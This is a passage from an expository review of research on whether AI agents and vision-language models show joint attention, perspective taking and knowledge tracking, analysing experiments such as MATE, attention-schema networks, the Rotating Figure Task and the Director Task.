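3. The listener, who sees both objects in a random order, picks one.
4. If the listener picks the target, training makes both agents more likely to repeat what they did.

At first the two agents succeed half the time by luck. If "ba" happens to work slightly more often for the cup, the speaker will use it more for the cup, and the listener will pick the cup more often on hearing it. They then succeed with "ba" even more often, until they are right every time.

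The speaker then needs only a list that matches each object to a syllable, and the listener needs the same list in reverse. The listener could use such a list just as well if the signals were coloured lights flashed by a machine. The two share reference in that they settle on the same object, but neither has to represent what the other sees, attends to or knows.

Pairing a speaker with a listener from a different training run shows how private the code is. Another pair is just as likely to use "ba" for the key, and agents from the two pairs would then misunderstand each other whenever one said "ba". With n objects and n syllables, there are n! possible codes (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), or 120 for five objects. If each pair learns one of them at random, a speaker and listener from different pairs will succeed on average 1/n of the time, which is no better than guessing.

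Real agents have this problem too. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, cite earlier studies in which communication methods that agents had learned together often failed with partners trained separately. Similarly, twins may invent words that their classmates don't understand, but the twins, unlike the agents, could presumably tell that their classmates were confused.

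### Coordinating with a stranger

Benintendi and colleagues asked whether attention could help agents coordinate with partners they had not trained with. In their Card Alignment Game, two agents see five coloured cards and must pick the same one. They deliberate for seven steps, then each chooses privately. Agents trained together can get a perfect score by always picking the green card, but a partner from another training run may always pick the purple one.

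Rewarding agents for matching attention, as Lee and colleagues had done, didn't solve this. Agents trained that way picked the same card as their training partner every time, but did no better than chance (20%) with partners trained separately. Changing the size of the reward across three orders of magnitude made no difference. The agents may have learned to attend to the same card by habit, just as they could have learned to pick it by habit.

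An existing method called other-play prevents such habits by showing each agent its own shuffled version of the colours and positions during training, so neither "green" nor "leftmost" refers to the same card for both agents. But this leaves them with nothing to base an agreement on, so they do no better than chance even with their training partner.

The new method, MATE, keeps the shuffling and gives each agent its partner's attention map from the previous step, converted to match the agent's own view of the cards. Training also pushes each agent to attend to objects its partner will soon attend to, with less weight on those the partner will get to later. MATE agents chose the same card as their training partner 87.2% of the time, and the same card as partners from other runs 82.3% of the time. Attention maps show the agents' attention gradually converging on one card.

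Removing any one of the three components reduced the score with new partners to chance. Without the shuffling, agents went back to private habits. Removing the partner's map left them with no information to coordinate on. When Benintendi and colleagues kept the map but removed the training that tied attention to cards, agents could still exchange attention, but new partners could not interpret its pattern.

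This is better evidence of coordination than a high score with a training partner, but an agent could play the card game well without understanding that its partner is aware of anything. Suppose each agent stays on its card if the other is attending to the same one, and otherwise switches to the other's card half the time. They start on different cards in 80% of games. Each time they differ, there is a 50% chance that exactly one will switch, which puts them on the same card. After six chances to switch during the seven steps, they would still differ in about 1% of games (0.8 × (1/2)^6).

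Benintendi and colleagues could test for mutual awareness by sometimes making the connection one-way and telling the agents which of them can see the other's attention. An agent that cannot see its partner's attention, but knows that its partner can see its own, should choose a card and stay on it, and the partner should follow. Unless they had trained on one-way games, agents with only the rule above would either keep switching half the time or have no instruction for this case. Staying on a card because the partner can see the choice is closer to recursive awareness than copying the partner is.

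Reading the map is also much easier than following a gaze, because the programmers tell each agent where its partner's attention is, so it doesn't have to work this out from the partner's head, eyes or movements. An agent could therefore succeed in this game and still fail at gaze following.

The advantage was less clear in more complicated games. In one, two agents had 50 steps to collect eight apples, and each apple required both agents. MATE agents scored 0.446 with partners from other runs, compared with 0.229 for agents trained in the ordinary way. In a cooking game, only one agent could see the recipe, and the other had to infer it from what its partner carried. With new partners, MATE scored 132.2 and a competing method that encourages varied behaviour scored 125.3, but the stated uncertainties (3.0 and 14.4) are too large to say which is better. The agents' fields of view overlapped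 for only about 262 of the 400 steps, so they often could not attend to the same thing.

Every unfamiliar partner in these experiments had been trained by the same method as the agent and differed only in its random starting point. Benintendi and colleagues have not tested MATE with people, who would show their attention by glancing or turning their heads.

### Does modelling one's own attention help?

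Attention schema theory suggests one way an agent might work out for itself what a partner is attending to. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano and his colleagues propose that the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, called an attention schema, which helps control where attention goes. They also propose that people use the same machinery to model what others are attending to. The first proposal draws on the engineering principle that a good controller contains a model of whatever it controls. The second implies that an agent that learns to model its own attention should get better at dealing with other agents.

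Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, compared five ways of combining attention with a second network with a memory. In some versions, the second network came before, after or alongside attention. In the version based on Graziano's theory, the second network learned to predict the result of attention, with the squared prediction error as a penalty. It could also switch off parts of the agent's attention.

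Liu and colleagues tested the agents in a game where a team had to keep away from ghosts and lost points for every ghost that any of them could see. The version with the attention schema did best, both in this game and in one where two agents had to clean a maze together. But they call the results preliminary and the advantage marginal. Better control of its own attention could help an agent spot a ghost or a dirty corner without knowing what its teammates are attending to. They left open for future work whether the second network represents the attention of others.

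Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, addressed that question more directly. They trained networks to tell apart two kinds of picture, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some of the networks also had an attention schema, adapted from Liu and colleagues' design, and learned to minimise

total loss = 0.95 × classification loss + 0.05 × attention-prediction loss.

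The second term measures the network's error in predicting its own attention. The network can reduce this error by predicting better or by making its attention easier to predict.

In the first experiment, a "sender" network classified pictures while the researchers recorded its attention. Each picture had 256 patches, and the network used one extra token to summarise the whole picture, so each record contained 257 × 257 weights for each of three attention components. The researchers kept one copy of each record intact and shuffled the weights within each component of another. They then resized both copies to the dimensions of an ordinary colour picture.

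A "receiver" network had to tell the intact records from the shuffled ones. It had first learned to classify a different pair of objects from the sender's. The researchers then froze everything except its final layers and trained those on 1,314 labelled records, keeping 146 for the test. They tried every combination of sender and receiver, with 27 measurements of each:

| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
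|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.87% | 70.61% |
| Sender without schema | 54.58% | 52.78% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Giving the sender a schema improved accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average, while giving the receiver one improved it by only 6. Farrell and colleagues conclude that a schema helps a network judge others' attention, but mainly makes its own attention easier for others to judge.

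The evidence that a schema helps the receiver is weaker than the average suggests. When the sender had a schema, receivers with a schema did ten points better than receivers without one. When the sender had none, the difference was under two points, which could easily be chance. A network that had learned to model attention in general should have had some advantage with senders that lacked a schema too. It may instead have been better at recognising attention produced by networks like itself.

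The records also differed because only a sender with a schema could switch off some of its attention weights, which were then recorded as zeros. Shuffling may be easier to detect in a pattern with many zeros. Training a sender with the switch but without the penalty for poor self-prediction would show whether learning to predict its own attention makes a sender more readable.

Even without these problems, telling an intact record from a shuffled one is a much weaker ability than tracking what another agent is attending to. Someone who knows no Finnish could learn to tell Finnish sentences from the same letters in random order without knowing what any sentence was about. Similarly, the receiver never had to identify which part of the picture the sender was attending to, or predict what the sender would do as a result.

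Farrell and colleagues based the task on an experiment in which people watched a spotlight move around a picture and judged whether it followed a real person's recorded eye movements or visited the same places in random order. People did better than chance without feedback, so they must have already known something about how attention normally moves. The networks received more than a thousand labelled examples, which could have taught them to recognise the difference by texture.

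In a harder version, the receiver would get two intact records from the same sender, along with the picture that produced one of them, and have to pick the matching record. Neither record would look disordered, so the receiver would have to connect the pattern of attention with the picture's contents. If the receiver also predicted when the sender would mistake a golf ball for a garbage truck, that would be reasonable evidence that it tracks the sender's attention.

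A second experiment tested whether an attention schema helps only by making the network more complex. Farrell and colleagues trained networks on one pair of objects and retrained their final layers on another. Networks with and without a schema did not differ significantly (p = .46), so extra complexity doesn't seem to help with every new task. The researchers warn against reading much into a null result, and they estimate that the test had only an 11% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed. The test also used ordinary pictures, so it doesn't show whether a schema would help a network recognise shuffled data unrelated to attention.

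The third experiment tested cooperation. Two networks coloured in the same picture over many turns, each choosing its pixels without seeing what the other would choose on that turn. They shared a reward of

R = 0.5 × new pixels / (1 + 1.7 × overlapping pixels).

Colouring 100 new pixels with no overlap would earn 50, but a single overlapping pixel would reduce that to about 18.5. This gave each network a strong incentive to avoid the pixels its partner was about to colour.

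Averaged over training, pairs in which both networks had a schema earned 2.04, mixed pairs earned 1.91, and pairs with no schema earned 1.76. Pairs with two schemas had about 6% fewer overlapping pixels than pairs with none. In mixed pairs, the network with a schema coloured few pixels, while its partner coloured more and more. Farrell and colleagues think the partner had learned to predict the network with the schema, which is consistent with the first experiment.

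A simpler possibility is that a partner that colours very little is easy to avoid, even without predicting where it will colour next. Networks that train together could also develop a private habit, with one always starting at the top and the other at the bottom. Pairing networks from separate runs, as in the card game, would show how much of the benefit depended on such habits.

### Learning what a pointing finger means

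Pointing is a more familiar way of directing a partner's attention, and its meaning depends on the situation. If two people are looking for a ball and one points to a cupboard, the other has to work out that her partner means the ball is inside and isn't just showing her the cupboard. Tomasello describes this as a recursive inference about what the person pointing intends the other to think. In a 2005 experiment by Tanya Behne and colleagues, 14-month-olds watched an adult hide a toy in one of two boxes but couldn't tell which. They found the toy by following her point.

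Kovač and colleagues gave a similar task to agents in the SocialAI School, a grid world. An agent looks for a hidden apple with the help of a scripted character, called the peer, which makes eye contact with the agent and then points to one of two objects. The agent receives the direction of the point as a number, so it doesn't need to recognise an arm in a picture. It trained by reinforcement learning with five kinds of object, including boxes, switches and levers. It also learned to open a door, but only in settings with one door and no peer.

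In the test, the peer pointed to one of two doors, a type of object new to the agent. The agent succeeded 95.2% of the time on the training tasks but only 45.2% with the doors, which is consistent with guessing. Agents also mastered the training tasks but failed with the new object when the peer instead named the object's colour, or said "hot" or "cold" as the agent moved around.

Kovač and colleagues say that passing would require a recursive inference, but an agent could also pass with a cue rule, by using whatever object lies in the direction of the point. The agent hadn't learned even this rule, and seems instead to have learned separately what a point means for boxes, for levers and so on. Its training may have made this more likely, because every door in it was the right one, which could have taught the agent to open the first door it reached.

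Another experiment was closer to a test of recursiveness. Before the agent made eye contact, the peer named the colour of one of the two objects at random. After eye contact, it named the colour of the correct one. A child who understood that the peer was now talking to her would rely on the second message and ignore the first. The agents never mastered this task, although similar agents mastered a version without the misleading message.

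Kovač and colleagues think the agents relied on the random colour because it was right half the time. Even an agent that succeeded might have learned only to ignore anything the peer says before eye contact. To rule that out, the researchers could have the peer make eye contact and then turn to speak to someone else. The order of events would stay the same, but the message would no longer be for the agent.

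Joint attention in Tomasello's sense also includes understanding that partners have separate roles in a common activity. Children who have played one part in a two-person game learn the other part faster than beginners do, while apes don't. Kovač and colleagues trained an agent to push a marble onto a machine after a peer had passed it across the room, then measured how quickly the agent learned to pass the marble itself. They compared it with an agent that had learned to push the marble alone.

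The agent with a partner learned the new role slightly more slowly. It had probably got used to waiting for the marble, whereas the other agent had always started pushing at once. Training on both roles in six other games removed this disadvantage but gave no advantage. These agents apparently treated their partner as part of the machinery that delivers marbles.

### Common ground in conversation

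A language model learns its words from public text, so it shares them with people and starts with a large advantage over agents that have only "ba" and "du". Kovač and colleagues tested language models in a text version of their world, where a caretaker named the colour of the box containing the apple. After reading five worked examples, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 got the apple in 75% of 20 trials. None of the five other models did so in more than 25%.

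When the examples involved other objects instead of pairs of boxes, GPT-4's successes fell from 15 to 11, a rate of 55%. Kovač and colleagues take this as a failure to generalise, like that of the agents trained by reinforcement learning, but a drop of this size could easily be due to chance, and GPT-4 has long been superseded. It also had to cross the grid within 15 steps, so it may sometimes have interpreted the colour correctly and still not reached the box.

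Two people do more than follow instructions to settle what they are talking about. They build common ground, the information they take themselves to share, by asking what the other person means, confirming that they have understood, and correcting misunderstandings. GPT-4 could do none of this in the experiment because it could only turn, move forward or use an object.

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to move "the meeting" to Friday, but her calendar has two, one about the budget and one about hiring. If the assistant moves the budget meeting without comment, it may have guessed correctly, but neither of them yet knows that they meant the same one. If it asks which she means, or says which one it has moved, she can confirm or correct it. In the referential game, this feedback comes from the computer, which tells both agents whether they succeeded.

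Like a false-belief test, a test of whether a language model does this needs a control. The control here is the same request with only one meeting in the calendar, which would expose a model that always asks for clarification. Even a model that responds correctly to both versions could just be counting the meetings in the calendar and following a rule.

The next test would be whether the model uses what it and the woman have agreed. Once she has said that she means the budget meeting, she should be able to say "invite Tom to it" without being asked again. The model can still follow this request without representing what she knows, because the earlier exchange is in the text it reads. In an ordinary conversation between one person and one model, both can read the same transcript, so a record of its contents can stand in for common ground.

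When a new person joins a conversation, the model's record contains information that this person doesn't have. Suppose a woman has been discussing a budget meeting with a model, and a colleague who hasn't seen the conversation takes over and asks what has changed. If the model answers "I've invited Tom to it", it has treated information in its own record as shared with him. A model that tracks common ground with each person would say "the budget meeting" to him, but could still say "it" to her. The Director Task uses a similar difference in what two partners can see, because the listener must ignore objects hidden from the speaker.

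## Can AI systems work out what someone else can see?

Suppose a woman standing behind some open shelves asks a man in front of them for the smallest cup. The smallest one he can see is in a compartment with a solid back, so she can't see it and must mean another cup. To choose correctly, he only has to judge which cups she can see, which is Level 1 perspective taking. If she asks for the cup on the left, he has to take into account that her left is his right. Psychologists usually count this as a spatial form of Level 2, which also includes judging whether she would read the number on a label as a 6 or a 9.

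### Following a line and changing the view

The man can answer a Level 1 question by imagining a straight line from the woman's eyes to the cup. If the line falls within her field of view and nothing opaque crosses it, she can see the cup. He would imagine the same line wherever he stood, so his own view doesn't interfere. But he can't use a line to work out whether she sees a 6 or a 9. For that, he has to ignore how the digit looks to him and mentally turn the scene until he is looking from her side.

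For a computer with exact coordinates, judging whether an object is to someone's left or right would be no harder than judging whether she can see it. On a map seen from above, let f = (f₁, f₂) be the direction a person is facing and d = (d₁, d₂) the direction from her to a cup. The first number in each pair measures how far right the direction points on the map, and the second how far up. The cup is in front of her if f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ is positive, and on her left if f₁d₂ − f₂d₁ is positive. People find Level 2 tasks like judging left and right harder because they start from their own view and have to transform it.

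*Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang et al., 2026) reviews evidence that adults make Level 1 perspective-taking judgements quickly, but take longer over Level 2 judgements the further the other person's view is turned from their own. Level 2 tasks, unlike Level 1 tasks, also activate the right temporo-parietal junction, a brain region that helps people distinguish their own perspective from someone else's.

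The age at which children manage Level 2 perspective taking depends on the test. In Jean Piaget's Three Mountain Task, a child looks at a model of three mountains and is asked to pick the photograph that shows what someone on another side of it sees. According to *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024), four-year-olds typically pick the photograph of their own view, and children become reliable only at seven or eight. Yet in 2011 Henrike Moll and Andrew Meltzoff reported Level 2 perspective taking in three-year-olds. Picking one's own view is called an egocentric error, and a child who was guessing would make it only some of the time.

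### The dot task

In Dana Samson's experiments, adults counted dots on the walls of a room and were slower when an irrelevant figure faced only some of the dots. Psychologists often call this the dot task. In 2016, Andrew Surtees and colleagues concluded that adults unintentionally track whether someone sees a thing but not how it looks to them, which fits the division into two levels.

Celia Heyes, who proposed the goggles test, has a simpler explanation. The figure points to one side, which draws people's attention to the dots there and slows their counting of the rest. Arrows should have the same effect, and they did slow people down in an experiment she and her colleagues published in 2014. This doesn't prove that people treat figures like arrows, since two different processes could cause similar delays. Putting opaque goggles on the figure separates the two accounts better, because the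 goggles change what it can see but not where it points.

In *Beyond Recognition*, Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2025) describe the question of whether perspective taking is automatic as still open. They cite a 2020 study by Cathleen O'Grady and colleagues, who concluded that it is spontaneous but not automatic. Researchers in this dispute accept that adults can judge what someone sees when asked, but disagree about whether a particular slowdown shows adults doing it. The same doubt applies to any test of an AI system in which following a pointer gives the right answer.

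### Taking food when a rival can't see it

One such test comes from research on chimpanzees. In 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues placed food between a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee, and the subordinate got more when the dominant couldn't see some of it. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2019) describes a simplified version in a grid world. A learning agent plays the subordinate, and a rival that stands still plays the dominant. The agent gains 1,000 points for eating food the rival can't see, loses 1,000 for eating food the rival can see, and loses a tenth of a point at each step. After 20 million training steps, the best kind of agent ate the food in 93% of the cases where it should have and left it alone in 99% of the cases where it should have.

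This world had no obstacles, and the rival could see everything within 180 degrees. If the rival was facing east, the agent only had to check whether the food was further west than the rival. The researchers also supplied the rival's orientation directly, so the agent didn't have to recognise a face or body. They could read from the agent's internal activations whether the rival saw the food, but the activations of an agent that merely compared two positions would contain that information too.

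Labash and colleagues call the agent's ability "level 0", meaning Level 1 behaviour after extensive training on the same task. The chimpanzees had no such training, and their food was sometimes behind a barrier. A stronger test would give the agent no further training and place a screen, then a pane of glass, between the rival and the food.

The experiment also showed that the best way to present the scene depended on whether the network had to judge what a rival sees or act on it. A network that only had to give the judgement learned fastest from a map with fixed compass directions. It passed 90% accuracy after four rounds of training, while a network that saw the world from the agent's own position had reached only about 83% after 20. When agents had to walk to the food, only those that both saw and moved relative to their own position learned the task well, probably because "move forward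 when the food is in front of you" is an easy rule to find.

### Turning the figure round

Vision-language models are not trained this way on a single task. Prunty and colleagues tested four OpenAI models. Two were 2024 versions of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The other two, o3 and o4-mini, date from April 2025 and reason at length before answering. The Rotating Figure Task shows a room from above, with a person in the middle who can face any direction and a symbol on the floor, such as a 6, which looks like a 9 when turned upside down.

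Each model answered 27,000 questions. Some were controls, in which it had to identify the symbol as it appeared in the image or say which wall the person was facing. For Level 1, it had to say whether the person could see the symbol, which was either in front of or behind them. For Level 2, it had to say what the symbol looked like to the person, or whether it was on their left or right. In a combined question, there were two symbols on the floor, and the model had to say, for example, what the one on the person's left looked like to them.

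The columns below give the angle between the person's view and the model's, where 0° is the same view and 180° is the opposite view.

| | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3: can the person see it? | 77% | 79% | 77% | 75% |
| o3: what does it look like to them? | 60% | 37% | 33% | 72% |
| o3: is it on their left or right? | 61% | 56% | 50% | 66% |
| o3: combined question | 77% | 52% | 27% | 31% |
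| GPT-4o-mini: can the person see it? | 40% | 60% | 68% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini: what does it look like to them? | 82% | 51% | 21% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini: is it on their left or right? | 72% | 53% | 43% | 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini: combined question | 75% | 36% | 12% | 2% |

Guessing would score 50% on visibility, 50% on left or right, and about 25% on the combined question. The angle between the views made no reliable difference to o3's accuracy on visibility, as expected of a system that traces a line of sight, but its accuracy on the combined question fell to near chance as the views diverged. Its visibility score may be too low, because it often gave answers that weren't among the options. The contrast is sharper in o4-mini, where, with the views nearly opposite, the model judged visibility correctly 98% of the time but got only 28% of the combined questions right.

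The Level 1 test demanded very little, however. In pilot trials the models couldn't tell from above which way the person was facing, so Prunty and colleagues added an arrow. A model then only had to notice which side of the person the arrow and the symbol were on. Even so, GPT-4o and o4-mini did worse when the person faced right, although a line of sight should be no harder to follow in that direction. With the arrow, o3 still named the wall the person was facing only 72% of the time.

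GPT-4o-mini mostly reported its own view. When the person's view differed, its score fell from 82% to 7% on appearance and from 75% to 2% on the combined question, and only this drop shows what it was doing. The higher scores are not evidence of perspective taking, because its own view was the right answer when the person shared it. At the angles where they shared a view, it did worse than chance at judging whether the person could see the symbol at all.

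### The mirror shortcut

On the Level 2 questions about a single symbol, o3 and o4-mini did best when the views were nearly the same or nearly opposite. Plotted around the full circle, their accuracy forms an M-shaped curve with peaks at 0° and 180°. People don't show this pattern, because they find the opposite view hardest.

A shortcut would produce correct answers at some viewing angles but not others. When two people face each other, swapping left and right gives the correct answer, and so does turning a 6 into a 9. But if the person faces the right-hand side of the image, a symbol in front of them lies to the right in the image, whether it is on their left or their right. A model that reports the side of the image will always answer "right", and one that swaps the sides will always answer "left", so each will be correct on half of the questions. Neither rule helps until the person turns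 far enough toward or away from the camera.

The answers about appearance are also hard to explain by mental rotation. When the views were nearly the same, GPT-4o was right only 31% of the time about what the symbol looked like to the person, although it identified 91% of symbols in the control. It apparently flipped symbols that needed no flipping. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling the models to pay attention to whether numbers appear as 6 or 9 from different angles. Yet at the same angles, it was right 75% of the time on the combined question. A system that rotated the scene should do at least as well with one symbol as with two.

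The shortcut should also have worked on the combined question when the views were opposite. At those angles, o3 answered 72% of the appearance questions and 66% of the left-right questions correctly. If it had applied both steps independently, it would have answered about 47% of the combined questions correctly (0.72 × 0.66), but it got only 31% right.

### The monkey and the card

*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests only the 180-degree turn, but on many more models. Each photograph shows a card printed with a string such as "81" and a toy monkey on the other side of the card. When asked what the monkey sees, a model can choose the rotated string ("18"), the string as the camera sees it ("81"), one that resembles the right answer ("78") or an unrelated one ("87"). The test uses 28 strings, each with the options in 12 different arrangements.

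Of the 103 models, 91.3% scored below the 25% that guessing would give. The average score was 9% and the best was 34%. The camera's view accounted for 76% of all answers and about 83% of errors. Writing out a chain of reasoning didn't help. DeepSeek-VL2's output, for example, stated that the monkey was looking at the back of the card and then that the number doesn't change.

The very low scores are harder to interpret because the scoring doesn't fit the scene as described. Wang, Li and colleagues describe the card as standing upright with the monkey facing its back. From there, a real monkey would see a blank sheet, or a mirror image if the card were transparent. A "d" would then look like a "b", but the answer scored as correct is "p", which is what someone would see across a table if the card were lying flat. A model that worked out the scene as described would find no correct option for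 many of the strings. This mismatch can't explain why some models answer that the monkey sees what the camera sees.

The researchers tested the component skills separately in 24 of the models. On average, these models recognised 90% of the time that the monkey's view differed from the camera's, and chose the right rotated string 26% of the time when no monkey was involved. They averaged 10% on the full task. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that the models have both skills but fail to combine them.

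That conclusion holds for a few models at best. The average rotation score of 26% is barely better than guessing, so most of the models had little rotation skill to combine with any other. They could fall below chance on the full task just by choosing the camera's view too often. The best evidence for a failure to combine skills comes from stronger models such as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which always recognised that the views differed and rotated strings correctly 51% of the time, but scored only 34% on the full task. Rotation scores also correlated strongly with scores on the full task (r = 0.75), which suggests that most models lack the rotation skill. The comparison included no GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

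Gao and colleagues had earlier found the same preference for the model's own view in 37 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their version of the Three Mountain Task used groups of cans and a doll. None of the models beat chance, and larger ones did no better than smaller ones. But all 37 beat chance at interpreting people's intentions in pictures of ambiguous social situations, and larger models did better. Scores on the two tasks were unrelated (r = 0.03).

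A model might therefore recognise intentions without being able to work out what someone else can see. But the intention pictures showed everyday scenes, in which an object or the setting often suggests what someone is trying to do, and the pictures of cans had no such clues. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that models may also have seen far more everyday scenes in training. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) pairs perspective taking with a more abstract test of intention, in which the only clue is how two triangles move.

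### When a Level 2 question needs only Level 1

Góral and colleagues asked both kinds of question about the same 144 photographs of a toy figure and an object. GPT-4o (August 2024 version) scored 87.5% on whether the figure could see the object, but 59% on where the object was from the figure's point of view. The other eight models scored between 39% and 59% on the first question, where chance is 50%, so they don't clearly show even Level 1 perspective-taking. Claude 3 Sonnet lost marks on 39 photographs because it objected that a plastic figure can't see.

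The second question didn't really test Level 2, so GPT-4o's results are weak evidence of Level 1 without Level 2, though they fit that pattern. Every object was in front of the figure or behind it, sometimes a little to one side, and "front" or "back" alone earned full marks. GPT-4o could have scored 87.5% again by answering "front" whenever it judged that the figure saw the object and "back" otherwise, but it didn't use those judgements.

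Many vision-language models are bad at judging direction, and the photographs provide better evidence about whether perspective taking depends on this ability. Góral and colleagues repeated the visibility question and gave the models the direction the figure was facing. This helped only slightly. Most of the models could already locate the object on the image's compass, but they often failed to combine its location with the figure's direction.

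### Requests from behind the shelves

The man at the shelves has to use what he knows about the woman's view without being asked about it. The Director Task measures this ability. A director stands behind a grid of 16 compartments, some with opaque backs, and asks the participant to select an object. Boaz Keysar and colleagues used the task in 2003 to study the limits of adults' use of theory of mind.

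Prunty and colleagues gave the task to the same four OpenAI models. In some trials, a hidden object also fitted the description, so the model had to ignore it. In others, the director asked for the leftmost or rightmost object, either "from your point of view" or "from my point of view". The percentages below are estimates from a statistical model of the results, averaged over image and text versions of the task.

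| | No hidden match | Hidden match | Left or right, model's side | Left or right, director's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 20% | 53% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 20% | 57% | 29% |
| o4-mini | 93% | 50% | 95% | 19% |
| o3 | 98% | 59% | 97% | 97% |

Prunty and colleagues classify ignoring hidden objects as Level 2, because the model has to set its own view aside. But the right answer depends only on what the director can see, which makes it Level 1 as defined here. So o3 had trouble with the level that is supposed to be easier, but not with left and right. It wasn't swapping left and right automatically, because it was equally accurate when the director said "from your point of view". But the director always stood directly opposite, so o3 only needed to know when to swap them. Placing the director at the end of the shelves would show whether o3 could do more than that.

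Poor image recognition doesn't explain the models' trouble with hidden objects. The text version listed the contents of every compartment and marked the hidden ones "[BLOCKED]", so a model could have succeeded by skipping anything with that label. Accuracy across the four models still fell from 95% to 42% when a hidden object matched the description, compared with 74% to 29% in the image version. The models seem to have searched for the best match to the description before accounting for who was asking. The task was designed for adults, who also make mistakes on it, so a human comparison would help, but Prunty and colleagues tested no people.

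Combining the two demands seems to have added no difficulty beyond what each adds separately. Among requests that used positions, accuracy averaged 86% with neither demand, 29% with either one alone and 9% with both. If each demand independently cut accuracy by about two-thirds, accuracy with both would be about 10%.

### Does Level 1 come first?

The model o4-mini judged visibility almost perfectly but failed the combined question, which is the clearest sign that Level 1 can exist without Level 2. There is no equally good case of the reverse. Although o3 did better on left and right than with hidden objects, it had a shortcut for left and right and could judge visibility when asked directly. The results therefore fit the order seen in children, as long as Level 1 means answering a question about what someone sees. Using that judgement to interpret a request is a further ability, and o3 was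 worse at it than at swapping left and right.

None of these studies followed a model through training, so they are evidence about whether the levels can be separated, not about which appears first. Level 1 performance is also unreliable in more natural scenes. *Beyond the Cartesian Illusion* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark, 3D-PC, on which image-recognition networks could judge depth and the order of objects but did very badly at judging what another viewer could see. OpenAI has released several generations of models since o3, and newer ones may do better on all of these tasks.

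One recent method is meant to add the step that the mirror shortcut skips. *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Bigverdi, 2026) describes a model that is shown a room with an X marked on the floor. The model generates a rough picture of the view from the X, then uses it to say whether an object would be nearer or further away, or on the left or right. Nobody is standing on the X, so this covers only the spatial part of Level 2. Prunty and colleagues' sideways-facing figures would be a good test of the method, because a model that draws the other person's view should do no worse at 90 degrees than at 180.

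## Is tracking who knows what easier for AI systems than tracking false beliefs?

Knowledge tracking means representing who has a piece of information and who lacks it, without representing what a mistaken person believes. A person can know where something is without currently seeing it. For example, a woman who has put her passport in a drawer and closed it still knows where it is. She could also know without ever having looked, if somebody had told her.

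Many philosophers have thought of knowledge as more complicated than belief because they analyse it as true belief that meets some further conditions. Antilici (2024) recounts in *Knowledge First* that the philosopher Timothy Williamson noticed what this implies for child development. If the concept of belief is part of the concept of knowledge, children should acquire the concept of belief first, but they seem to acquire the concept of knowledge first.

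### The case for knowledge first

Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge before belief*, argue from studies of animals, children and adults that knowledge is the more basic notion. They identify four features that distinguish knowledge from other mental states:

- People can only know things that are true.
- Being right is not enough. A man whose house key has fallen out of his pocket, but who has forgotten that there is another in his jacket, is right that he has a key on him without knowing it.
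- An observer can tell that someone knows a thing that the observer doesn't, such as where to buy an Italian newspaper.
- Knowledge isn't tied to sight or to any other single sense.

Apes seem to represent other individuals' knowledge in the third of these ways. In a 2009 experiment by Krachun and colleagues, a person saw which of two containers held food, but the chimpanzees and bonobos did not. The containers then changed places while everyone watched. The apes tended to take the container that the person reached for, as if using the person's knowledge to fill a gap in their own. They ignored the person's reach when they had seen for themselves that the food was in the other container, so they weren't blindly following the hand. In another version, the containers changed places while the person wasn't watching, so the apes should have chosen the one the person didn't reach for. Five-year-olds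 managed this, but the apes did not.

Other experiments separate knowing from merely being right. An experimenter hid food in a container while someone watched, then took it out and put it back when that person couldn't see. The person would still be right about where the food was, but apes and monkeys did not predict that he would look there. They did predict it when the person had watched the experimenter remove and return the food. An observer who expected people to go to the food, or to where they last saw it, would have made the right prediction both times.

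Human infants may also take account of what others know. Six-month-olds who see someone repeatedly reach for one object over another usually expect her to keep preferring it, but not if she couldn't see the other object. Phillips and colleagues say there is uncontroversial evidence that infants understand how knowledge affects action. That claim now looks too strong, because the many-laboratory study of 2025 did not find the predicted difference in toddlers' anticipatory looks.

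The evidence from speech is firmer. Toddlers use the word "know" before they use "think", and young children often deny that someone "thinks" something if it is false, as if they had been asked whether the person knows it. Adults judge whether someone "knows" something faster than whether they "think" it. French speakers do too, although "think" is the more common verb in French. If people worked out knowledge by first working out belief, they should be faster with "thinks". But saying that someone "thinks" a shop is open hints that it may be closed, and that hint could slow people down regardless of how they work out what someone knows.

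A more serious weakness of many comparisons between knowledge and false belief is that when a person knows where an object is, a viewer can predict where she will look just by remembering where it is, without thinking about her. This applies to an experiment in which adults watched films while doing a second task that occupied their attention. They made systematic errors about where a mistaken person would look, but none when the person knew where the object was. A true-belief control has the same limitation. The experiments in which food leaves a container and returns are much better evidence of knowledge tracking, because remembering where the food is would have led to a prediction that the animals didn't make.

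### Replies to the argument

Sobel (2021), in *There's more to consider than knowledge and belief*, finds the argument sound within its scope but thinks it omits numerous cases in which belief seems to develop before knowledge. Wellman and Liu's scale may contain an example, since North American and European children understand diverse beliefs before they understand ignorance. These children understand knowledge before false belief, but not before every kind of belief.

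Bender and Gatewood reply in *Knowledge is belief* that culture and language shape how the ideas of knowledge and belief are related, which fits the reversal of these steps among children in China, Japan and Singapore. Nagel (2020) raises a different difficulty in *The distinctive character of knowledge*. Anyone who knows something also has a true belief about it, so when a woman goes straight to the right drawer, it can be hard to say why we should explain this by her knowledge rather than her belief.

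Phillips and colleagues also distinguish which ability is more basic from whether one depends on the other. They deny that attributing knowledge depends on attributing belief, but take no position on the reverse. So their view is compatible with a system learning to attribute false beliefs without first learning to track knowledge.

### What would a system that tracked only knowledge predict?

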